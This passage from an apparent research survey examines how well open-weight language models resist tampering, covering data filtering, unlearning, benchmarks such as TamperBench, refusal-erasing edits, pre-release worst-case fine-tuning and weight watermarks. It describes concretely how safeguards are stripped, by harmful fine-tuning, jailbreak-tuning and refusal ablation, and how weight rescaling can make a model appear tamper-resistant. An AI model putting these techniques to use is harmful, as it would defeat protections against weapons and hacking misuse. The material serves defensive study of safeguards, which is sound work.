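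The researchers also added false biology to the filtered data, hoping that a model that had learned false facts would be slower to learn correct ones. The false documents often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores instead, perhaps because they taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

A developer who filters has to decide what to remove before paying for pretraining. Unlearning starts from a finished model and needs far less data. In a simple version called gradient difference, the developer minimises

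L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ),

where L_forget is the loss on text about the unwanted subject and L_retain is the loss on text the model should still handle well. Other versions train the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject, or scramble its activations there, as the safeguard underneath TAR does. Fine-tuning attacks reversed most of that safeguard's effect.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a perfect unlearning method would do better. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two gave almost identical outputs. A method that works by changing a model's outputs could hardly achieve more. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned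 it much faster, so its weights still held something useful for Korean that its outputs no longer showed. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. The copy learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, which suggested a way to make unlearning last.

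### Distilling an unlearned model

Developers don't normally have the equivalent of the English-only model, because making one means filtering the data and retraining. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then trained a fresh model on its predictions. The fresh model learns English from those predictions but little Korean, because the unlearned model behaves like one with hardly any Korean. In some cases the fresh model resisted retraining almost as well as one trained on filtered data. It was less resistant when the unlearning had been poor. In arithmetic, for example, one method left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while a better method left it with 80% and 1.3%.

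Training a fresh model is expensive. A cheaper variant, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0 the copy is intact, and with α and β both at 1 nothing of it remains. The developer then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model, normally until it has regained 95% of that model's performance on what it should keep. Larger values of α gave more resistance but required more training. In the small language and arithmetic models, the strongest setting matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to judge every document.

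The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made knowledge about biosecurity and hacking return more slowly under attack, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original pretraining data. Companies already often distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so they could apply unlearning first at little extra cost.

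### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with unlearning during pretraining. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most strongly medical documents from a training corpus, which made up a fifth of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to raise the model's loss on medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

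| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, suppression during pretraining multiplied the data an attacker needed by about 20, while unlearning afterwards multiplied it by 1.5. The model's general loss hardly changed, though it became somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. The amounts of data are still small. At the average length of the papers used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, the 2.09 million tokens needed after suppression equal about 340 papers, and the 0.10 million needed with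 neither method equal 16.

Filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it still had an effect after 305 million tokens. The main reason is probably that the two studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting tokens once the model could predict medical text, and a model may learn the vocabulary and style of such text long before it can answer exam questions. They also tested only small models and pretrained each from a single random seed.

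A model that performs worse on a subject before an attack can be easier to retrain on it. Training programs keep running averages of past gradients to guide each step. Glarou and Jaggi compared sharing these averages between ordinary training and suppression with keeping them separate, in a model with 224 million parameters. Before the attack, the model's loss on medical text rose by 25.2 with shared averages and by 8.1 with separate ones. But the attacker needed only 2.5 times as much data to retrain the model with shared averages as with filtering alone, compared with 3.4 times for the model with separate averages.

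### The *Deep Ignorance* models after rescaling

In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues challenged the main evidence for filtering. They had shown that rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it trains without changing its answers, and they applied this to the unfiltered and strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. They rescaled the queries and keys in every attention layer, then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on WMDP biosecurity questions, keeping 100 others for testing. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over three runs.

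| Model | Training questions | Held-back questions | Median steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on everything the filter removed. A developer could therefore make a model look tamper-resistant in this kind of test without removing any knowledge.

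Rosati and colleagues' data does not establish their suggestion that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once an evaluator accounts for scaling. They sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. A real attacker could speed up either, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. The filtered model also remained six points behind on the held-back questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has trained on. With 100 questions and three runs, though, that gap could be due to chance.

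The attack was also quite different from the original. It trained on exam questions instead of scientific papers, and for 293 steps instead of 10,000. The exam questions included the ones that other models could answer from the options alone, so some of the improvement may come from learning to guess. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, which is more reasonable. The experiment shows that the original comparison was incomplete, because an attacker can rescale a model with almost no effort and O'Brien and colleagues did not test that.

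Some claims for filtering were also too strong. When the University of Oxford announced the study, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training, but the filtered models' scores rose under attack in the study itself. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the October paper by early December 2026, although EleutherAI had invited other researchers to look for cases where filtering is less resistant than the study suggested.

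### Why a model with no information can learn quickly

Even perfect filtering does not necessarily prevent fast retraining. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that has two parts. One part does the useful work and learns only from safe data. The other is their one-number example, which outputs a·x. Because the filter has removed all data about the forbidden task, a starts at 0 and stays there, and the weights contain no information about the removed data. An attacker can still train this second part to output x in one step, without changing the useful part.

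Retraining is this fast because the input already contains the answer, and the model needs only one number to pass it to the output. A real model that has learned the surrounding subject has a milder version of this advantage. In an experiment with BERT-Tiny, a pretrained model with no earlier training on the task learned to tell two news topics apart in about 75 steps, while a model with random weights had not learned to do so after 1,000. A filtered language model has still learned a good deal of general biology, which probably makes the missing facts easier to learn.

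The way a developer removes knowledge can matter even if the resulting models are equally bad at the forbidden task. Suppose the part of the model for that task outputs a·b·x instead. If a is 0 and b is 1, one training step is again enough to relearn the task. If both are 0, the gradient for each weight is zero, so plain gradient descent changes neither unless the attacker first adds noise. The order of the training data can matter too. When Rosati and colleagues gave a model with 160 million parameters a fixed amount of training on a task, it tended to relearn the task faster if that training had come late. Documents that slip through a filter may therefore do more damage near the end of pretraining.

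The one-number example is weak evidence about real biology, because biology involves thousands of separate facts that no single number can supply. An attacker has to find those facts, and counting training steps doesn't measure that effort. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can be useful and may slow an attack.

### Search results and general skills

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of a language model, each answerable from the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when it was in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this improvement, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning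 together with the supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper could also read it without a model. This is a good argument when the person only needs to look up a fact, but it is less convincing for a highly capable model that could read many papers, explain them to a beginner and combine them into a plan. The model's ability to use documents it is given could also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give trusted users a model connected to a restricted library and give everyone else the model alone.

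Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from a project on safety pretraining, which aims to make models safer during pretraining itself. One was trained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt containing harmful examples. They suggest that a filter can remove a precise fact because few documents contain it, whereas a model's willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact.

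By the same reasoning, hacking should be harder to filter out than biosecurity knowledge. Finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding code, which developers want their models to do well. A filter could remove hacking guides and published attack programs, but a model that writes good software would still have much of the necessary skill. Removing that skill would probably mean giving up much of the model's ability to program. When GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, it started from published security fixes, so it did not have to remember the flaws from pretraining. Lee and colleagues' results on hacking do not settle the question, because WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions and does not test whether a model can break into anything.

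## How resistance to tampering is measured

Researchers who design a defence usually also design its first test, and outsiders who test it later tend to get worse results. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but the best defences tested by outsiders held for only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap comes from the units, since each step uses several examples, and 300 steps at 16 examples per step use 4,800 examples. But there is also a gap when both sides count steps. TAR's designers, for example, cut their claim from 5,000 steps to 500.

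Results from different papers are also hard to compare, because papers use different attacks, judges of harm and limits on how much ability a model may lose. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *TamperBench* with software that puts any open-weight model through the same attacks and scoring. Their test is a good example of how to measure tamper resistance, and it shows how much the result depends on choices that a reader may not notice.

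### One test, step by step

The attacker in TamperBench has the weights and wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still about as capable as before. The test includes nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, to represent a business that accidentally damages the safeguards. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples, and three of these are forms of jailbreak-tuning, a method from Murphy and colleagues that also trains the model to comply with a manipulative prompt. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

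Testers then search for the settings that make each attack work best. Fine-tuning can fail because the steps are too large or too few, and a tester who tries only one configuration may mistake a badly run attack for a good defence. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each of the eight fine-tuning attacks on each model, using earlier results to choose the settings for later trials. A trial could use 1,350 examples and last up to 1,024 steps. They ran the ninth attack only once per model because it takes seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run, which brought the total to 321 attempts on each model.

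After every tampering attempt, they checked whether the model was still useful by testing it on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with ten options per question. They rejected any attempt that lowered the score by more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 45% had to score at least 40.5% afterward.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own scoring method. A language model acts as the judge. It decides whether an answer is a refusal (R = 1) or not (R = 0), and grades from 1 to 5 how specific (S) and how convincing (C) the answer is. The score is

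h = (1 − R) × (S + C − 2)/8.

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that agrees to help but contains nothing useful. After the malicious attacks, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of requests, and its average grades were 4.82 and 4.75. Its score was therefore 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.85.

The final step is to report the worst case. If H is the average StrongREJECT score and U the MMLU-Pro score, the result for a model θ is

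H_max(θ) = the largest H(θ′) among all attacked versions θ′ with U(θ′) ≥ 0.9 U(θ).

This allows for an attacker who keeps only the best of many attempts, but it is not a true worst case, since a better attack could do more damage. The search also optimized only for harm and applied the utility limit afterwards, so it may have missed settings that score well on both harm and utility. However, Hossain and colleagues used the same requests to choose the best attempt and to report its score, which slightly overstates the attack's strength.

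### What TamperBench found

The main test covered 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning was almost as damaging, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

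Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences, in the form their designers had released. TAR was the only defence to lower the worst score much, from 0.88 to 0.76. It also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack, from 0.45 to about 0.18. The TAR model failed to give the letter of an option in 22% of its answers. When Hossain and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers regardless of format, the score rose only to 0.24, so the answer format did not cause most of the loss.

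The utility limit compares the attacked model with the defended one, so it doesn't measure the damage done by the defense itself. An attacker on TAR had to keep a utility of only about 0.16. If a test reports resistance without the defended model's starting ability, a developer could score well by releasing a model too weak to be of much use to an attacker.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. Four of the seven, including Booster, changed the average score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the attacks still reached averages of at least 0.70. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used for CTRL did similar damage,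 so CTRL's result may be due to the training set-up and not the defence.

Because models of 8 billion parameters are small, some of the attacks were run on larger ones, with 30 trials each. The figures are StrongREJECT scores.

| Family | Attack | 8 billion parameters | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3 | Jailbreak-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |
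| Llama 3 Instruct | Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |

Larger models were no more resistant to tampering. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are many times larger still, and nobody has run the full test on them, but these figures give no reason to expect them to do better.

Some defences worked against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps, made only 2% of the examples harmful, and searched for the defence settings that best resisted it. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama-3-8B each scored 0.56 after this attack. Booster with tuned settings lowered the score to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and 0.41 for the Llama model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22. The researchers searched for the best attack again after tuning each defence, so these gains are not specific to one fixed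 attack. Under the full-strength attack, however, models with the same tuned defences scored at least 0.82. The defences may be worth having for a fine-tuning service, where a customer has to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, but they are of little use once the weights are public.

### The judge and the utility limit

How well a defence appears to work can depend on which model judges the answers. Hossain and colleagues scored the answers twice, once with GPT-4o-mini following the grading instructions and once with a much smaller model trained to imitate such scores. One of the released defences, CRL, tries to make a model's activations for different harmful requests resemble each other, so that it can't answer any of them in detail. Under malicious attacks, CRL appeared useless when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, with the defended and undefended models both averaging 0.85.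 It appeared slightly helpful with the smaller judge, which gave the defended model 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76. The two judges agreed on broader comparisons, such as which model families ended up more harmful.

Other tests of harm agree only partly with StrongREJECT. When an attack raised a model's StrongREJECT score, it usually raised the scores on three other tests too, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.71. The lowest correlation was with the 1-to-5 grading that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. Kuo and colleagues' figures for SEAM and TAR come from yet another judge, which gives only yes-or-no ratings, so a vague harmful answer can count as much as a detailed one.

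StrongREJECT also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. Russinovich trained models to give decoys, which are fluent procedures with one fatal error. These would probably score highly for being specific and convincing. A tester who relied on this score would conclude that the defence had failed, even where it had made the answers useless to an attacker.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model resisted. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the one with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.84, but they refused almost equally often (12% and 10%). The small model scored lower because it wrote worse answers. The score before the attack also matters. Mistral-7B-Instruct ended at 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before the attack, so its safeguard was already weak.

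The utility limit excludes models that comply with every request but have lost most of their knowledge. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B scored as most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Even relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness scores, most clearly for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. No value is correct, because a lenient limit counts broken models as dangerous, while a strict one excludes models that have lost some general knowledge but never refuse, which an attacker would gladly use.

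MMLU-Pro is a fair measure of general ability. When an attack cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming fell as much in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. But MMLU-Pro did not track LAB-Bench, which tests skills in biological research. A model can therefore pass the utility limit after losing the skill an attacker wanted, or fail it while keeping that skill. Chance will also sometimes decide whether an attempt passes the limit, because a score near 45% on 560 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, and the limit for such a model is only 4.5 points below its starting score.

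### The whole run or only the end

TamperBench looks at a model before an attack and after it. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, object that this treats a safeguard that lasted 400 steps like one that failed at step 50, if both have gone by the end. They tested models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combined the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral. At step t,

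TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The integral is the average of this product over a run of T steps:

TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt.

The published formula omits the 1/T factor, but the reported scores, all below 0.4, only make sense with it. Multiplying safety by capability at each step before averaging prevents a model from scoring well by being safe early in the attack and capable later. A model with safety 0.9 and capability 0.1 at one step, then 0.1 and 0.9 at the next, scores 0.09. Averaging safety and capability separately and then multiplying would give 0.25.

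Of the eleven models ranked, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special defence, scored 0.316. Three defended versions of the slightly older Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training, 0.297 with circuit breakers and 0.145 with TAR, the lowest of all. (The paper's text gives TAR 0.161, which would still be last.) Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while its activations are being disturbed. Each test had only 100 questions, so the difference between its 0.321 and the undefended model's 0.316 is not meaningful.

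The TAR model's safety score averaged 0.917, which means it got about 8% of the biosecurity questions right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. A model that scores so far below chance is probably failing to answer in the required form, as the TAR model often did in TamperBench. The test counts every unusable answer as ignorance of biology, which makes the safety score too high. Unusable answers also make the capability score, 0.144, too low.

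The integral is also a doubtful measure of resistance for an ordinary model, because any model with little knowledge of biology will look safe from the first step. Phi-3-Mini had no biosecurity safeguard of the kind TAR adds. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data may explain its rank, which would make the rank an effect of filtering. But the integral can't distinguish a model that resists learning from one that started with little knowledge.

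Testing throughout the run is still useful because Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recovered for a while before getting worse again, so a test at a single step could give an unusually good or bad result. But how long a safeguard lasts matters only if the extra steps burden the attacker, and Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether getting harmful training data is a more serious obstacle, and neither of these two tests measures that difficulty.

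### Attacks that need no training

None of the nine attacks in TamperBench erases the refusal direction from a model's weights, so a defence could do well on the benchmark and still fail against the edit that defeated SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports tests of this kind on Qwen3.5-9B, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into pretraining, and on a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Harmful answers rose substantially when the researchers erased refusal inside the model, and also when they combined a malicious system prompt with forced opening words in the answer. The paper recommends testing changes to prompts, activations and weights before a release.

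Each edit takes little time, so an attacker can try many versions, which makes the number of tries the most important choice in the test. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of a Llama-3.1-8B model protected by SEAM. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests, from three collections, answered by at least one of the versions tried.

| Edited versions tried | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
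|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, picked at random | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 10, picked at random | 26 | 28 | 36 |
| 1, picked using separate requests | 58 | 84 | 8 |
| 5, picked using separate requests | 69 | 95 | 90 |
| All 96 | 73 | 96 | 93 |

A tester would judge this model robust after one random edit but broken after five sensible ones. The HarmBench column shows that testing a single version can mislead even when that version is chosen carefully.

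These figures also count success more generously than TamperBench does. TamperBench needs one altered model that does well on all the requests together, while Kuo and colleagues allow a different version for each request. Let s_ij be 1 if version j answers request i and 0 if it doesn't, with n requests in all. Then

(1/n) Σ_i max_j s_ij ≥ max_j (1/n) Σ_i s_ij,

because the left side can use the best version for each request, while the right side has to settle on one. Which side is appropriate depends on the attacker. Someone who keeps all 96 copies and reads every answer can achieve the left side. Someone who wants to upload a single stripped model for others to use gets the right side.

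Combining attacks can matter as much as repeating them. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, the edit succeeded on 41% of BeaverTails requests and a forced opening on 20%, but together they succeeded on 80%. On TAR models the combination was sometimes worse than the edit alone. Testers can't tell in advance which combinations will work, and they can't try them all. Casper and colleagues list pruning, quantisation, model merging and distillation among the changes that can weaken safeguards, and note that researchers have not yet used them deliberately against defences built to resist tampering.

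### How dangerous a model is without safeguards

If every safeguard can be removed, a developer also needs to know what the model could do without them. The developer can find out by removing the safeguards before release and testing the model. Testing the model's abilities is easier than guessing how hard an attacker would try to remove its refusals.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as

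E = (share of dangerous requests it complies with) × (share of related exam questions it answers correctly).

The safety gap is a model's score E after its safeguards are stripped minus its E as released. E is the model's compliance with dangerous requests multiplied by its knowledge of dangerous subjects. The researchers measured compliance with over 1,000 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. They measured knowledge with the WMDP exam, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They used two separate tests because a single test of both would require dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing those would itself be a risk.

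In biology, Llama-3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters scored from about 55% to 85% on the exam, and removing the safeguards hardly changed their scores. Compliance was usually below 5% before removal and as high as 95% after. At 95% compliance, E would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards in place, E was below 0.05 at every size but one. Someone who tested only the released versions would therefore have found most of these models about equally safe, although the largest would be far more useful to an attacker who removed the safeguards. Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern.

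The method used to remove the safeguards affected the quality of the models' answers. Models fine-tuned to comply did 10 to 30 percentage points worse on harmless trivia questions than before, while models with refusal edited out did about as well as the originals. The exam scores had not revealed this loss. A developer who removes a model's safeguards by crude fine-tuning may underestimate how capable the model would be if a more careful attacker removed them.

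E can overstate how dangerous a model is. A model that guessed every exam answer and complied with every request would still score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that E may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the exam. The gap between a model's scores before and after removal can also be misleading. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a smaller gap because it already complied more often than the other models before removal, not because it was safer. The stripped model's own score is more informative than the gap for a decision about release.

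### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

A serious attacker might do more than remove refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They used OpenAI's own training methods to simulate an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

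Further training that rewarded compliance brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. The researchers also trained the model for biology, with access to a web browser, and separately for hacking. They compared it mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

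The biology model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It scored higher than the experts on long written questions but not on finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that also had a browser. The model trained for hacking improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error, and solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly because it used time and tools poorly, not because it lacked specialist knowledge.

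OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology data in pretraining. Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this made gpt-oss worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This suggests that halving the data on a subject is not a safeguard. It doesn't contradict the filtering results in *Deep Ignorance*, which aimed to remove the relevant documents entirely.

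OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The evaluation group METR (2025) conducted an external review of the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. It addressed all six of the most urgent ones at least in part, for example by reporting how often the model refused before and after the training. OpenAI did not publish the scores at which it would have rated the model High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the result should have counted as a pass, although they can check how OpenAI tested the model.

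Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not have reached the worst case, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and an attacker could do more pretraining on the missing biology documents. It was still a much stronger test than others ran. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

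### Inkling and the moving baseline

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran a similar study before releasing its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests across many kinds of harm, testing by four outside organisations, and fine-tuning meant to bring out the model's most harmful abilities. Of the outside organisations, FAR.AI tested weapons knowledge and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, mentions tests on versions with refusals suppressed. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

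This is a conclusion about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what anyone can already download. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier models. The reasoning is sensible for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already public, but small increases can add up over many releases. If ten developers in turn each release a model 3 points more capable at something dangerous than the best open one before it, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though together they have added 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that failing to advance the frontier is not enough by itself, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

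A marginal comparison also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but by September 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 was far better at hacking than any of them. A developer using GLM-5.3 as the baseline could reach the same conclusion about a model much more dangerous than gpt-oss.

A developer can gain time for testing by releasing a model in stages. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 2026) announced that customers could use and fine-tune the model on the company's service while its weights stayed closed. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. If those tests had gone badly, it could still have withdrawn the model.

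## Watermarks in generated text when the weights are public

A developer that can't stop people from altering its public model may still want to recognise text the model generates. Output watermarks allow this, but the standard kind works only while the developer runs the model. Since 2023, researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights instead. Detectors recognise nearly all the text marked by several of these methods. The marks usually survive quantisation and pruning, but a few hundred to a few thousand steps of further training on ordinary text remove most of them.

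### Counting favoured words

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the most widely studied text watermark, which it calls KGW after its inventors' initials. Before choosing each token, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to compute a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a "green list" of favoured tokens and a "red list" of the rest. It then adds a fixed amount δ to the model's score for every green token and picks the next token as usual.

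Because a model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, adding δ to the scores of green tokens multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 50%, it rises to 88%. If the model was 99% sure of a single red token, the green tokens together rise only from 1% to 7%. The watermark therefore rarely forces a wrong word into a name or a line of computer code, but it also leaves little trace there.

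A detector needs the text and the key. It works out the green list at every position and counts how many tokens, G, came from it. If the lists hold a share γ of the vocabulary and the text has T tokens, someone writing without the key should use about γT green tokens by chance. The detector measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If each green list contains half the vocabulary, an ordinary text of 200 tokens will have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A watermarked text with 130 green tokens therefore has a z-score of 30/7.07 = 4.24. With a threshold of 4, which ordinary text exceeds about once in 30,000 times, the detector flags the watermarked text. If someone fine-tunes the model and the count falls to 110, the z-score drops to 1.41 and detection fails. It would fail even at a threshold of 1.64, which wrongly flags 5% of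 ordinary texts.

A detector can still find a weakened watermark in a longer text. If 55% of the tokens are green, z equals 0.1√T, so it reaches 4 after 1,600 tokens. The detector might therefore identify a long report or a series of posts from one account, but not a product review. The formula treats each token as independent evidence, so it is unreliable for repetitive text.

### Why the mark disappears from a downloaded model

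KGW changes the program that picks the tokens and leaves the weights unchanged. A company that runs its own model controls that program, and Google uses a watermark of this general type, SynthID, on a large scale. People who download a model can run it with other software, which Gu and colleagues point out may not include the watermark. Anyone who removes the watermark on purpose gets the original model back with no loss in quality.

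Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that open models also make watermarks on closed models less effective, because as open models catch up, someone who wants unmarked text can use one of them instead. This leaves a gap wherever the law requires AI output to carry a mark.

A watermark carried in a model's weights has to change the probabilities the model produces. It also has to survive changes to the weights, which Gloaguen and colleagues call durability. They include ordinary changes, such as compressing a model or training it for a new task, as well as attempts to remove the watermark. They cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, as evidence that people routinely share edited versions.

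The developer must also never publish the unmarked weights, because anyone who had them would have no reason to use the marked ones. This rules out watermarking a model that is already public.

### Training a model on watermarked text

Gu and colleagues trained a model to imitate another one that had a watermark. The teacher was Llama 2 7B with KGW switched on, and the student was the same model without it. In the first version, the student learned to match the teacher's adjusted probabilities at every token of ordinary text x by minimising

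L(θ) = average over x of Σ_t D_KL( f_w(p_teacher(· | x_<t)) ‖ p_θ(· | x_<t) ),

where f_w is the watermarking rule and D_KL is the same divergence that researchers use to compare safety-trained models with their base versions. In the second version, the teacher wrote 640,000 watermarked passages and the student trained on them. This needs nothing but the teacher's text, so a model that someone copies from watermarked answers can pick up the mark too.

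Both versions worked when the watermark was strong and simple, with δ at 2 and green lists that depended on one previous token. The measure was the p-value, the chance that ordinary text would score at least as high. The student's median p-value was 7 in a billion in the first version and 8 in 10 million in the second. The teacher's was far smaller, but both of the student's values are low enough for reliable detection.

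When the green lists depended on two previous tokens, the median rose to 0.1, which is almost useless. Five times as much training brought it down to 0.012. The median probably rose because there were far more lists to learn. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one previous token gives 32,000 lists and two give about a billion. Strong watermarks also made the writing less natural. The students' text had perplexities of 17.6 and 19.2, as measured by another model, compared with 11.8 for the unmarked model. Most of that increase came from the watermark itself, since the teacher's text scored 16.5.

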